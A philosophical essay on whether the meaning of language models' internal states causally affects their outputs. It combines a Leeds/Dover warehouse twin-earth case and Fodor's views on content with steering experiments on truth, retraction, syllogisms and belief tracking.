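We can build a version of Twin Earth for networks. Two warehouses, one in Leeds and one in Dover, log every movement of their goods in lines such as "A7 is on shelf 2". A7 is the code for kettles in Leeds and for toasters in Dover. Both warehouses follow the same schedule, so after a year their logs match character for character. Each warehouse then trains a small language model on its own log, with the same starting weights and settings. If the hardware also does the calculations in the same order, the two models end up with identical weights.

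When someone asks where A7 is, both models compute the same activations and print "shelf 2". If externalism applies to them, the state in the Leeds model represents that the kettles are on shelf 2, and the state in the Dover model represents that the toasters are on shelf 2. Steering both models with the same vector will change their outputs in the same way. No experiment on the models' internals can detect the difference in content, and no part of their output depends on it.

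Some philosophers would accept this description of the models. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies externalism to neural networks and explains that someone could know everything about a language user's computational architecture without knowing what its words mean. When Chalmers describes how to work out an AI system's attitudes from its computations, he repeatedly adds "relevant environmental facts". A model could be connected to the environment through the people who wrote its training text. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), if a word refers to something because of the history of its use, a model may inherit this reference from its data. In the same way, people today can think about Eisenhower without having met him. In Leeds, the history would run from the kettles to the workers who recorded them, and then to the model.

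But there are several ways to resist this argument. One is to hold that words get their meanings from their relations to each other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that Piantadosi and Hill take this view of language models. It implies that the two warehouse models share all their contents, since their internal relations are the same. Another is to question whether the models' states are about the kettles at all, rather than something later in the causal chain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts an objection by Fodor to simple causal theories of content. A dog causes a pattern of light, which causes an image on the retina, which causes brain activity, and it is unclear why the activity should represent the dog rather than the light. Similarly, the warehouse models' states may be only about entries in a log, which are the same in both places.

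*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) raises a more general doubt. The classic arguments for externalism start from facts about how people use language, such as the fact that we let experts correct us about what our words refer to. If we had used language differently, those arguments would fail. A model trained only to continue warehouse logs doesn't defer to anyone, so it isn't obvious that externalism applies to it. The doubt seems reasonable for the warehouse models, but less so for a chatbot that has learned from billions of sentences by people who do defer to experts.

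Even if externalism applies, the warehouse case is too narrow to support the argument. It shows only that the difference in content between kettles and toasters doesn't affect the output. The difference between being on shelf 2 and being on shelf 5 could still affect it, because a change in what the model represents about the shelf comes with a change in its activations. An opponent can say that the activations alone cause the change in output and the content merely accompanies them, as smoke accompanies the heat that melts wax. That may be true, but the warehouse case can't establish it, because it covers only differences in content that come with no difference inside the model.

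A recent experiment suggests that we should also be careful with the word "intrinsic". *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes moving activation patterns from Qwen2 into another model, Phi-3. Compared with a control, the patterns shifted Phi-3's output toward material related to the original input, but when Phi-3 then generated text freely, that text diverged from the original content. The paper therefore describes its result as the transfer of a vehicle, not of a content. The two models have different weights, so this isn't a twin case, but it suggests that what an activation represents, if it represents anything, depends on the network around it. If only the activation's intrinsic properties could be relevant, we would have to exclude its role in the network as well as its link to kettles, which would rule out syntax along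 with content.

### Fodor's laws about content

Fodor accepted that mental processes respond only to form, but he also wanted to defend everyday explanations by belief and desire. In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, which Stich quotes, he said that a psychological theory endorses propositional attitudes if it describes states that meet three conditions:

1. They are semantically evaluable, so it makes sense to ask, for example, whether a belief is true or a desire is satisfied.
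2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalizations that people implicitly rely on when they explain behavior by beliefs and desires are largely true of them.

A content epiphenomenalist could accept the second condition alone, since a soprano's plea can have a meaning and also break a glass, without the meaning helping to break it. The third condition is more demanding. Everyday generalizations connect states by their contents, so, as Fodor requires, the causal relations among the states must match the relations among their contents. Segal, in *Keep Making Sense*, describes someone who thinks that no dragon is furry and that Fafnir is a dragon. If she considers whether Fafnir is furry, she will probably conclude that he isn't. We can predict this effect of her first two beliefs from their contents alone.

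Fodor distinguished a law from the mechanism behind it to explain how content can have this role when the brain responds only to form. Devitt quotes Fodor's example of the rough law that tall parents have tall children. The mechanism is genetic, and a description of it mentions genes but not tallness. It would still be odd to conclude that the parents' height is irrelevant to the law. Similarly, in Fodor's view, the laws of psychology are about content, and computation is the mechanism that makes them hold.

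In "Making Mind Matter More" (1989), Fodor argued that laws linking content to behavior are enough to make content causally responsible for behavior. On his account, a property is causally responsible for an effect if a causal law connects the two. The law can have exceptions, as laws in many sciences do, as long as it holds when other things are equal. For example, a winding river wears away its outer bank unless it freezes or someone lines the bank with concrete. For people, one such law might be that someone who wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will keep them dry will take one, other things being equal. They might not if they are late or their hands are full.

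Fodor also argued that we can't replace these laws with laws about syntax, because different computations can produce similar psychological effects. For example, the activations of the two LLaMA models that Marks and Tegmark steered have different numbers of dimensions, so a vector for one can't be added to the other. A generalization about positions in activation space covers only one model at a time, whereas "a model that represents a statement as true will label it 'TRUE', other things being equal" covers both, as well as models that nobody has built yet.

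The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to relying on laws like these. One is that "other things being equal" may make a law empty. If a model represents a statement as true but labels it false, we could say it was lying, playing a character or badly damaged. If we can add an exception whenever the law fails, the law can never be wrong. The river example suggests an answer, because we can find out whether the river froze without looking at the bank. We would need the same kind of independent evidence for a model's exceptions. Another objection is that mental properties may not appear in laws, for example because we understand people by imagining ourselves in their place, which doesn't require laws. The exclusion argument also remains a threat, because even if there is a law about content, the behavior still has a complete physical cause.

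### Is matching the same as causing?

Gottfried Leibniz held that the mind and body never affect each other. They agree because God arranged them in advance, like two clocks that always strike together although neither makes the other strike. Fodor also requires a match, so a state could meet his requirement even if its syntax did all the causing and its content merely matched. A calculator meets a version of it, since pressing "2 + 3" causes it to display "5", which is the correct sum.

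The standard examples don't help Fodor. Devitt's typical law that refers only to form is that someone who believes a conditional and its antecedent tends to infer its consequent, whether the beliefs are about rain, dragons or anything else. The prediction about Fafnir is similar, because anyone who thinks that no D is F and that f is a D will tend to conclude that f is not F. We needed to know which beliefs the person had only to see that they shared the right terms. Such inferences are therefore a poor test of whether content matters, even though they are good examples of causes that respect content.

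Stich can also account for Ana's umbrella, even though nothing in the logical form of "it will rain" connects it with umbrellas. His "fat" syntax classifies a state by its causal links to stimuli and behavior as well as to other states. Ana's belief would then be a state that dark skies tend to cause and that, together with a certain desire, tends to make her pick up an umbrella. Whether this removes content depends partly on how content is defined. On some theories, which Chalmers groups under "use", a state has its content partly because of what it leads the system to do. The more of these links Stich includes in syntax, the closer he comes to describing what these theories call content.

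Fodor's best answer to the comparison with clocks is that a mechanism is much more closely connected to its law than one clock is to another. A river's flow, for example, is made up of the movements of its water molecules, so the two aren't separate processes that happen to agree. Devitt accepts that a higher-level theory can be compatible with a lower-level one, but only if it explains something the lower-level theory doesn't and its properties supervene on those of the lower-level theory. Otherwise we could rescue any refuted common-sense belief by saying that it belongs to a different level. Devitt argues that Fodor's theory fails both requirements.

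The failure of supervenience is the more serious problem. The movements of the molecules guarantee that the river flows, but the Leeds model's weights and activations don't guarantee that its state is about kettles, because the Dover model shares them and its state is about something else. So the comparison with ordinary mechanisms fails for the part of content that depends on surroundings. It may still hold for the difference between shelf 2 and shelf 5.

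Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand more than matching. An interventionist such as Michael Rescorla would say that content causes the output if a suitable change in the content would change the output. Dretske instead thought that past learning can give a state its power over behavior because of what the state indicates, which would explain why the match exists.

A different objection to Fodor is that thought usually depends on much more than meaning. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, agrees that if someone thinks P, and also thinks that P entails Q, the content of these thoughts influences the step to Q. But he thinks such cases are rare. When we listen to a conversation, we act on the parts that are new, important or relevant to our plans. If Ana hears the same rain forecast twice, its meaning doesn't change, but she fetches an umbrella only after the first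 report. Content therefore isn't enough to determine behavior, but it can still be one of the causes, since Ana would not have fetched the umbrella if the first report had forecast sunshine.

### When content and syntax come apart

By the time of his 1994 book *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor held that content consists of information, which he understood as a causal or lawlike relation between states of the brain and things in the world. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, reconstruct the problem he then faced:

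1. If mental states have content and computation is the mechanism behind them, some computational conditions must be sufficient for having that content.
2. Content is information, so it is a relation to things outside the thinker.
3. No computational conditions are sufficient for a relation to things outside the thinker.

Together, these premises rule out a theory that combines informational content with computation. Fodor compared expecting an inner state to guarantee an outside relation to expecting that having ears could guarantee having siblings. He rejected the first premise as too strong, because psychology needs only a reliable connection between syntax and content, which can have exceptions if they are rare and unsystematic. In his example, looking like a dollar bill doesn't guarantee that something is one, but the two go together very reliably because the police catch counterfeiters.

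The connection between syntactic form and content can fail in two ways. Sometimes two thoughts have the same content but different syntactic forms. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and was horrified at the idea of marrying his mother, although they were the same woman. On Fodor's theory, the two thoughts carry the same information, yet they had very different effects. In twin cases, two thoughts share a syntactic form but differ in content.

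Fodor replied that cases like that of Oedipus must be rare accidents, since practical reasoning would be useless if people often failed to realize that two names stood for the same thing. Segal doubts that we have any special mechanism for finding out such facts when we need them. He imagines sitting at a roulette table with £1,000 and wanting to bet it on the winning number, which happens to be 2. He could easily bet on 2, but he has no way to find out in time that it is the winning number. This situation is normal, so "other things being equal" shouldn't excuse it as an exception.

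Language models seem to have the same problem. Chalmers reports that when researchers edit a fact in a model, the edit can be sensitive to words rather than concepts, so the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If the two words express one concept, a law about that concept would predict the same effects from both. A defender of content could reply that the two words have different contents for the model, as they might for a person who had never connected them. But using this reply every time would be too easy, because content would then follow syntax by definition.

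Fodor said that twin cases don't occur in our world or in any world with similar laws. Brook and Stainton think he may be right, and they don't claim to have refuted his project. But they point out that he promised something that would keep content and computation together, and instead explained why we don't need it. If nothing keeps them together, their agreement looks like a lucky accident. Brook and Stainton suggest natural selection as a candidate, since animals whose inner states stopped matching the world would not survive long.

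Training is the obvious candidate for what keeps a language model's states matched to the world, but it rewards the model for predicting text, so it can match them only as far as the text reflects the world. Training would correct a warehouse model that put A7 on the wrong shelf, but it can't correct a model for confusing kettles with toasters if the warehouse logs never distinguish them. Fodor's claim that twin cases don't occur is also less reassuring for language models, because a company with two warehouses could make twin networks fairly easily, while nobody can make a second Earth with different water.

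### Narrow content

One way to answer the argument from surroundings is to find a kind of content that twins share. Fodor proposed this in *Psychosemantics* and called it narrow content. As Stich explains, he treated it as a function in the mathematical sense, which takes a context as its input and gives a broad content as its output. For the warehouse models, the function for the state behind "A7 is on shelf 2" is:

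| Context | Broad content |
|---|---|
| Leeds | The kettles are on shelf 2 |
| Dover | The toasters are on shelf 2 |

The narrow content is the whole table, and both models share it. If the Leeds model had been trained in Dover, its state would have been about toasters. The state behind "A7 is on shelf 5" has a different table, so steering can still change narrow content. An experiment can test whether the change matters. A researcher who wants to know why a model answered "shelf 5" loses very little by ignoring the difference between kettles and toasters.

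A common complaint is that nobody can say what a narrow content is. "Water is wet" expresses what the woman on Earth believes, and her double doesn't believe that. Stich thinks we can easily fix this by writing "believes that [water is wet]", with brackets, and applying it to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their doubles. His own objection is that narrow content is too coarse for psychology. If a trusted friend had told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would have believed it, and so would Stich. The two beliefs have the same broad content, so on his account they have the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds that could give Stich this belief could not have given it to her. A psychology that treated the beliefs as the same would miss these differences.

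There is also reason to think that some of our concepts are narrow, meaning that their content doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings. Segal considers phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists wrongly thought was released when things burned. He imagines twin worlds where the chemists' theory is true, each with a different substance that fits it. Since our chemists' concept can't have been about any one of these substances in particular, it probably covered anything that behaves as phlogiston was supposed to. The chemists in the twin worlds could then have had the same concept despite being around different substances, so the concept would be narrow. The argument is persuasive for theoretical terms like "phlogiston", but less so for names, since "Eisenhower" does not seem to cover everyone who resembles Eisenhower.

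Narrow content, like the table above, isn't true or false until we choose a row, so if content is what can be true or false, narrow content falls short of being content. It also doesn't answer the argument from form, because the layers of the Leeds model respond to numbers, not to the table or the kettles. Fodor had dropped narrow content by 1994, when he turned to the information-based theory.

### Describing behavior widely

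The twins behave in the same way only if we describe their behavior as bodily movement. We usually describe behavior in other terms, and in those terms the woman on Earth reaches for water while her double reaches for XYZ. On this reply, broad content explains behavior described in this wider way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of waving to a friend. Brain signals explain why the arm moved, and a thought about that friend explains why the movement was a greeting to them.

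Fodor objected that this makes the connection too easy. If we explain why the woman's drilling was drilling for water by saying that she was thinking about water, the explanation is true because of what the words mean. According to Baker's *Content and Context* (1994), Fodor therefore required that a difference in causal power lead to different effects as a matter of fact, not as a matter of meaning. The link between thoughts about water and drilling for water doesn't meet this requirement, but a link between thinking about topology and getting a headache would, because it would be a discovery about the world.

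Baker describes a case meant to meet this requirement. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community, a word that sounds the same covers only jadeite. Two physical duplicates, one from each community, appear on identical quiz shows, and each has to identify a piece of nephrite. Both say "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the prize and the other contestant wins nothing. Their beliefs have different contents, their answers have different results, and no rule of language guarantees that a belief about jade will win a prize.

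The case meets Fodor's requirement, but it is doubtful that the contestants' beliefs explain who wins. The two hosts apply different standards to the same sound. The problem is clearer in the warehouses. Suppose both models print "Fetch A7" and a robot obeys, bringing a kettle in Leeds and a toaster in Dover. If we swap the models, the robot in Leeds still brings a kettle, although the model giving the order learned its codes in Dover. The current setting explains what arrives, and the model's history makes no difference.

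Even in the same place, the two models can be described as behaving differently, since the model from Dover is arguably still asking for a toaster and getting the wrong thing. Fodor made a similar point about people, whose requests for water remain requests for water wherever they go. But the order counts as a request for a toaster only because the state behind it is about toasters, and Fodor's requirement excludes that kind of connection by meaning.

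Baker's stronger, more general argument is that any test strict enough to rule out broad content would also rule out other relational properties that scientists use. *Being a planet* is one of them, since a rock is a planet only if it is suitably related to a star. Fodor agreed that scientists classify things by such properties all the time. If Baker is right, the first premise of the argument from surroundings is false as it stands, and opponents of content need to explain what is wrong with content in particular. One possible explanation is that a planet's star still affects it through gravity, while the kettles in Leeds no longer affect the model once training is over.

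### Is structure really intrinsic?

Figdor grants that representations have effects only because of their structure, or because of properties that supervene on it, but she denies that we know this structure to be intrinsic. If the structure of a brain state depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, content could be one of the properties that supervene on it, and twins in different surroundings would not be structural duplicates.

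Figdor's first reason comes from chemistry. In 1978 the chemist R. G. Woolley argued that a molecule has the ball-and-stick shape we normally picture only because it interacts with its surroundings, so it would not keep that shape if it were alone in the universe. The picture gives each nucleus its own fixed place, but quantum mechanics requires nuclei of the same kind to be indistinguishable. Chemists have not settled the matter. Figdor needs only the possibility, since it shows that we can't assume structure is intrinsic. Her second reason is that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by what they do. The fusiform face area, for example, is named for its response to faces. If the categories of neuroscience already refer to the things that people perceive, brain states may not be intrinsic in the way the argument requires.

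Figdor claims only that a computational theory of the mind leaves room for content to have effects, not that she has shown it does. But neither of her reasons fully supports even this weaker claim. A molecule may need some surroundings to have a shape, but this doesn't mean its shape depends on its history or on what it is about. And naming a brain area after faces doesn't show which of the area's properties produce its effects.

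She thinks the same question is open for artificial neural networks, but it looks much less open there. The Leeds and Dover models have the same numbers throughout, and these numbers determine what each model will print. Researchers do use facts outside the model to identify some structures, such as truth directions. If the two warehouses had different facts behind their identical logs, researchers there might label different sentences as true and arrive at different vectors. But adding either vector would have exactly the same effect on both models.

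## Do the effects of steering follow the meaning of what is steered?

No experiment on the warehouse models could distinguish representing kettles from representing toasters, but steering could change whether the models represent A7 as being on shelf 2 or shelf 5. For differences like this one, researchers can check whether a steered state has the effects we would expect from its meaning. Fodor's requirement that causes match contents lets us predict many of those effects.

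### Predictions for one false belief

Take the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Suppose a researcher shows it to a model, adds a truth direction to the activations over its last words, and then asks further questions. The researcher also asks the same questions after the same sentence without the push, because a model may play along with whatever its prompt asserts. If the push makes the model believe that Chicago is in Canada, its answers should differ from the unpushed ones as follows:

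| What to check | Example | Expected effect of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | "What currency do shops in Chicago use?" | "Canadian dollars" becomes more likely |
| Negation | "Chicago is not in Canada" | The model becomes readier to call this false |
| Paraphrase and translation | "Canada contains the city of Chicago"; "Chicago se trouve au Canada" | The model becomes readier to call these true |
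| Choices | An American in Boston has no passport and can fly to Chicago or Houston. Which should she pick? | "Houston" becomes more likely |
| Unrelated statements | "Oslo is in Norway"; "Oslo is in Kenya" | No change |

Some rows are more informative than others. Steering that made every sentence look truer would pass the row on paraphrase and translation and fail only the rows on negation and unrelated statements. The negation row is weak evidence that the effects depend on the belief's content about Chicago, though, because anyone could predict the result from the word "not" alone. Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that large models are moderately coherent has the same limitation. By contrast, predicting the answers about currency and passports requires knowing something about Canada. The choice between flights also requires the model to combine the new belief with a traveler's goal, as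 in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

A real belief might still fail some of these tests. A person who became convinced that Chicago is in Canada would have to adjust other beliefs, but the new belief doesn't determine which ones. She might conclude that the border runs south of Chicago, or that there is a second Chicago. She might also remember paying in US dollars there and drop the new belief. One failed test is therefore weak evidence against a real belief, especially if it concerns a remote consequence. Each experiment below tests one or two of these predictions.

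### Moving a premise and measuring the conclusion

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether steering a model's activations on one statement changes how it represents another statement that depends on the first. Some of their prompts contained a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. After the question came two premises labeled as correct: that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and that December falls in its winter. The prompt ended with a statement that one of the two answers was correct or incorrect. A probe used the activations over this final statement to estimate the probability that the answer was right.

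The premises support "December" and count against "June", so pushing them toward false should make "December" less probable and "June" more probable. Schouten and colleagues applied this push at layers 8 to 14 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Across the dataset, answers that the premises supported became less probable, and answers that the premises contradicted became more probable. If the push had just made everything look falser, both kinds of answer would have become less probable. They conclude that a premise's position along the direction partly determines the position of related statements.

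The effect was small, at most about ten percentage points, and the push could also have produced it by garbling the premises. A garbled premise neither supports nor contradicts either answer, so the probabilities of both would move back toward the middle, as they did here. To rule this out, a push would have to make "December" less probable than it is with no premises at all. The researchers also read the answer's probability off the same direction inside the model that they had used for the push, so the result concerns how one internal state affects another, not what the model would write.

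Their other tests, which changed the prompt instead of the activations, gave mixed results. Adding relevant premises moved the probes' probabilities in the right direction. But with probes trained on prompts without premises, an unrelated premise, or one made of random characters, often moved the probability nearly as far as a relevant one. Training the probes on prompts with premises reduced this effect to roughly half that of a relevant premise, which is still a serious failure by the standard in the last row of the table.

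Labeling the premises incorrect had a larger effect for science questions than for descriptions of pictures. With the most accurate probe on the science questions, a supported answer in the smaller LLaMA-2 model had an average probability of 92 percent when the prompt labeled the premises correct, 60 percent when it labeled them incorrect, and 50 percent without them. In a second set of prompts, the premise described a picture that the model couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the conclusion was "The children are wet". For pairs like this one, labeling the description incorrect lowered the average only from 90 to 81 percent, compared with 51 percent when there was no description. An average of 81 percent seems much too high for a conclusion whose only support was labeled incorrect, even though an incorrect description might be nearly right, since there could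 be three wet children instead of four.

### Taking back an answer

Retraction is closer to the kind of behavior that people explain by beliefs. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia gave models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", followed by an answer such as "Hillary Clinton", and let the models continue. They used a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separately about the relevant facts, such as where Clinton was born. The three main models therefore knew enough to correct themselves, but they retracted at most 26 percent of these answers.

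Yang and Jia computed a steering direction from correct and incorrect answers to unrelated quiz questions, none of which involved retraction. When they pushed the activations at the last token of a model's answer toward "incorrect", the models retracted over 70 percent of all answers, compared with almost none after a push toward "correct". The retractions could also include suitable facts. In one case, the model retracted its answer that the poet Giannina Braschi was born in Panama City and added that she was born in San Juan. The steering direction contained nothing about Braschi or San Juan, so the model must have combined the general push toward "incorrect" with information about her that it already had.

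The pushed models also retracted correct answers. In one version of the test, the researchers added the word "is" after each answer so that the model couldn't stop there. The push then made Llama-3.1-8B retract 97 percent of its wrong answers, up from 57 percent. But only half of its retractions were of wrong answers, and about half of the answers in the test were correct, so it must have retracted nearly all of the correct ones too. We should expect this if the push changes a belief, because someone who is convinced that her answer is wrong will take it back even if it is right.

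The direction might instead mean something like "contradict what came before". The text a pushed model writes after retracting a *correct* answer would help to decide between these two readings. If the model believes the answer is wrong, it should also tend to get the person's birthplace wrong or question some other part of the answer, whereas if it is only contradicting, it might write "is not the answer" and then give a birthplace that fits the question. With stronger pushes, some models started writing "nor" or "Nope" straight after the name, which suggests that contradiction is at least part of what the direction encodes.

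Rewording the request made little difference to the steered results. Across three other versions, one of which began with a false statement about Barack Obama's birthplace, Llama-3.1-8B retracted between 6 and 47 percent of its wrong answers without steering. It retracted between 83 and 89 percent when steered toward "incorrect" and less than 3 percent when steered the opposite way. This supports the prediction about paraphrase, although the researchers reworded the question, not the statement they steered. Other representations seem more fragile, as *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* reports that models' representations of other people's beliefs are sensitive to changes in the prompt. Effects may carry over even less reliably between languages, since editing a model's facts about "cheese" can leave its facts about "fromage" unchanged.

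Yang and Jia also tried the push on school mathematics problems in which Llama-3.1-8B had made a mistake partway through. Pushing toward "incorrect" at the mistake led the model to the right final answer in 20 percent of these cases. Nwadike and colleagues had failed to improve a model's puzzle solving by steering along directions for being on the right track. The difference makes sense, because a signal that something is wrong is useful when it comes at the mistake. But Yang and Jia had to know where the mistake was to apply the push there.

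### Combining a push with evidence

Beliefs also respond to evidence. If steering makes a language model more confident of something, the model should need less evidence to become convinced of it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes this relationship mathematically. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief, the confidence it has before seeing any evidence, and treats examples in the prompt as the evidence.

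Their beliefs are about characters. A typical question asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say something like "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The prompt first gave up to 128 similar questions with the answers that a certain character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, would give. The researchers also added a vector for the character and measured how often the model's next answer matched it. Their equation is

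log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The odds are the probability that the model answers in character divided by the probability that it doesn't. N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the strength of the push. The starting log odds are b, and a sets how much each unit of push adds. The last term is the evidence, where γ sets its overall weight and α makes each further example count for less. (This α has nothing to do with the α that stood for steering strength earlier.)

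With the invented values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, four examples add 2 to the log odds. Without a push, the log odds are then −2, a probability of about 12 percent. A push of m = 1 raises the log odds to 0, a probability of 50 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take 16 examples without a push, and 36 if the model were pushed away from the character with m = −1.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average behavior at some push strengths and predicted its behavior at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five characters. They also predicted how many examples it would take to make the character's answers more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The pattern did not hold for very strong pushes, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

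The questions provide good evidence that the effects follow meaning, because the answer in character was "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. A vector that only favored the word "Yes" would have improved the match on one half and worsened it on the other. To raise the overall match, the same vector had to make "Yes" more likely after some statements and "No" more likely after others, depending on what each statement said.

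The equation is weaker evidence for belief. Bigelow and colleagues derive the steering term by assuming that the model computes its log odds as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with fixed weights. Under that assumption, adding a vector to the activation must add a fixed amount to the log odds, whether or not the activation represents anything. It was still a real discovery that examples and steering trade off so regularly. But every example in the main experiments supported the character, so a good next step would be to mix in examples that count against it, which should make the model less confident if it is weighing evidence.

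Even then, the content would be something like "the speaker is a narcissist", which is very different from the belief that Chicago is in Canada. Bigelow and colleagues expect steering to add the same amount to the log odds whatever the input. That suits a character trait, which should show up in many conversations, but steering toward a false belief about Chicago should leave most conversations unchanged.

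### When a push changes the wrong judgment

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming that canines exist, though its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. People often confuse validity with truth, and language models make the same mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, when asked for an immediate verdict, recognized all the valid syllogisms with true conclusions but only 61 percent of those with false ones.

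They then looked for the source of the confusion inside the model. They found a plausibility direction, which separated conclusions the model labeled true from those it labeled false, and a validity direction, which separated syllogisms it labeled valid from those it labeled invalid. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between these two directions, it was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models they studied most closely. Between the validity direction and directions for two other yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a request is harmful, it was much lower, from −0.17 to 0.13.

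Bertolazzi and colleagues flipped a large share of the model's validity judgments by adding the plausibility direction at some of the late layers. Adding the validity direction also flipped judgments of truth. These effects are unsurprising geometrically. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push along one also moves the activation along the other by 60 percent of the push's length. But the changes aren't logically justified, because learning that some dogs are canines gives us no reason to think that a particular pair of premises entails it.

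This result supports content epiphenomenalism more than any other in this group, since position predicts the effect and the supposed meaning doesn't. One reply is that people make the same mistake, and few would conclude that the content of human beliefs does nothing. Fodor required only that everyday generalizations about beliefs be largely true. Another reply is that the researchers may have named the directions too precisely. If both directions partly mean "acceptable", steering along either should affect both judgments. This second reply needs independent support, because otherwise we could rename a direction after every surprising result.

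Bertolazzi and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, greater similarity between the validity and truth directions was correlated with more confusion between the two judgments. They also subtracted the average activation during the truth task from the average during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to Qwen2.5-32B's activations while it judged validity. Before this, the model was about 35 percentage points more accurate when the conclusion's truth value matched the correct verdict than when it didn't. Afterward the gap was 7 points, and overall accuracy was about the same. It looks as though the model had partly been judging truth instead of validity, and the vector shifted it toward judging validity. People make this kind of error too, and it is compatible with content having effects.

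### Swapping one content for another

Most of these pushes were general, toward "true", "incorrect" or "valid". A more direct test replaces one specific content with another, as in the swap of Chicago for Toronto. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories about what people believe. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. Llama-3-70B answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds. In a second story, Carla goes first and the drinks are different, so the answer is "tea".

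The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the run on the first, one layer at a time. From layer 56 onward, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. This isn't very informative, because by then the activation probably already encoded the answer, so they were copying the answer itself. But at layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

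Prakash and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a pointer from the thing it points to. At the middle layers, the activation encodes where in the order of the story to look, not yet which drink Carla has. Later layers use this position to fetch the drink. Carla's drink comes first in the second story, so the copied activation amounts to "the first drink", which in the first story is beer. The researchers had predicted this answer from their account of the model's steps.

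Each story has only two drinks, so anything that steered the model away from coffee might have led it to beer. Random damage is still an unlikely explanation, because a damaged model could also have stuck with "coffee" or answered "unknown", which the instructions allowed. The pointer resembles Fodor's narrow content because it yields beer in one context and tea in another. Someone who thinks only form matters can reply that it is only a memory address, like a reference to a cell in a spreadsheet. The two descriptions are compatible. The result shows that a researcher can move one part of a belief report and correctly predict a new answer from what that part represents. But the beliefs are Carla's, so they tell us little about what the model itself believes.

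### Belief or acceptance?

A lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted throughout a trial without believing it. She draws conclusions from it, denies whatever contradicts it and chooses her witnesses accordingly. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this state acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't tell acceptance from belief, because both influence what a system does, both apply to many subjects and both have to be fairly coherent. Their main target is probing, but the objection applies to steering too, since the lawyer could pass every test in the table while she is in court.

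Philosophers distinguish the two states by what changes them. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Acceptance also depends on what is at stake, so the lawyer might not trust her client with her savings. A researcher could therefore steer the model toward the sentence about Chicago, then ask it a pub quiz question and ask it to advise a traveler who will miss a funeral if border guards turn her back. If the model goes along with the sentence in the quiz but raises the question of a passport with the traveler, it may only have accepted the sentence for the purposes of the quiz. The test is imperfect because a person with an uncertain belief would also double-check before a funeral.

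Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could make such fine distinctions, but Schouten and colleagues have begun to test a related one. They asked whether a model's assessment of a conclusion depends on the prompt's claim about the premise or on the model's own assessment of it. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version depended more on the prompt than the original version did. Taking a statement as given because a user has asserted it, even against one's own assessment, is much like acceptance. Steering experiments on chatbots therefore also need care, because steering may change only what the model takes for granted in the conversation.

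This objection is much more damaging to the claim that models believe things than to the claim that the effects of steering follow content. The lawyer acts on what she accepts, which is that her client is innocent. If she accepted that he was guilty but insane, she would call different witnesses. So a steered state could be acceptance rather than belief and still have effects that follow its content.

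Friedman and Duede prefer to begin with behavior. They describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which language models read and argued about a topic, after which both their stated views and their choices had shifted. For example, a model might say whether single-use plastics should be banned and then choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The study bears on the prediction about choices and tests a wider range of behavior than most steering experiments. But a long debate changes many things inside a model at once, so the study can't show which state produced the new choice. Steering is better suited to identifying that state, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

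Some philosophers raise a broader doubt about representationalist folk mentalism. This view holds that having a belief or desire means having an internal representation with the appropriate content, and that language models have such states or at least robust precursors of them. The critics argue that it is premature to accept this view because neither probing nor intervention has yet found such representations in state-of-the-art models. They don't claim that the representations are absent, and they see their argument as a guide to what researchers should look for.

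Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more favorable in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each of several theories of representation, including informational and causal ones. But Friedman and Duede report that even Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether models use these representations in the way that beliefs require. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a model could have representations without having beliefs.

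The critics seem right about belief for now. Retraction comes closest to a belief guiding behavior, but it concerns only whether an answer is right, and the effect on premises and conclusions was small. These experiments also used open models from 2023 to 2025, and stronger models might do better or worse. However, the case against folk mentalism doesn't settle whether content has effects. The pointer to "the first drink" is not a belief, but its effects still followed from what it represented.

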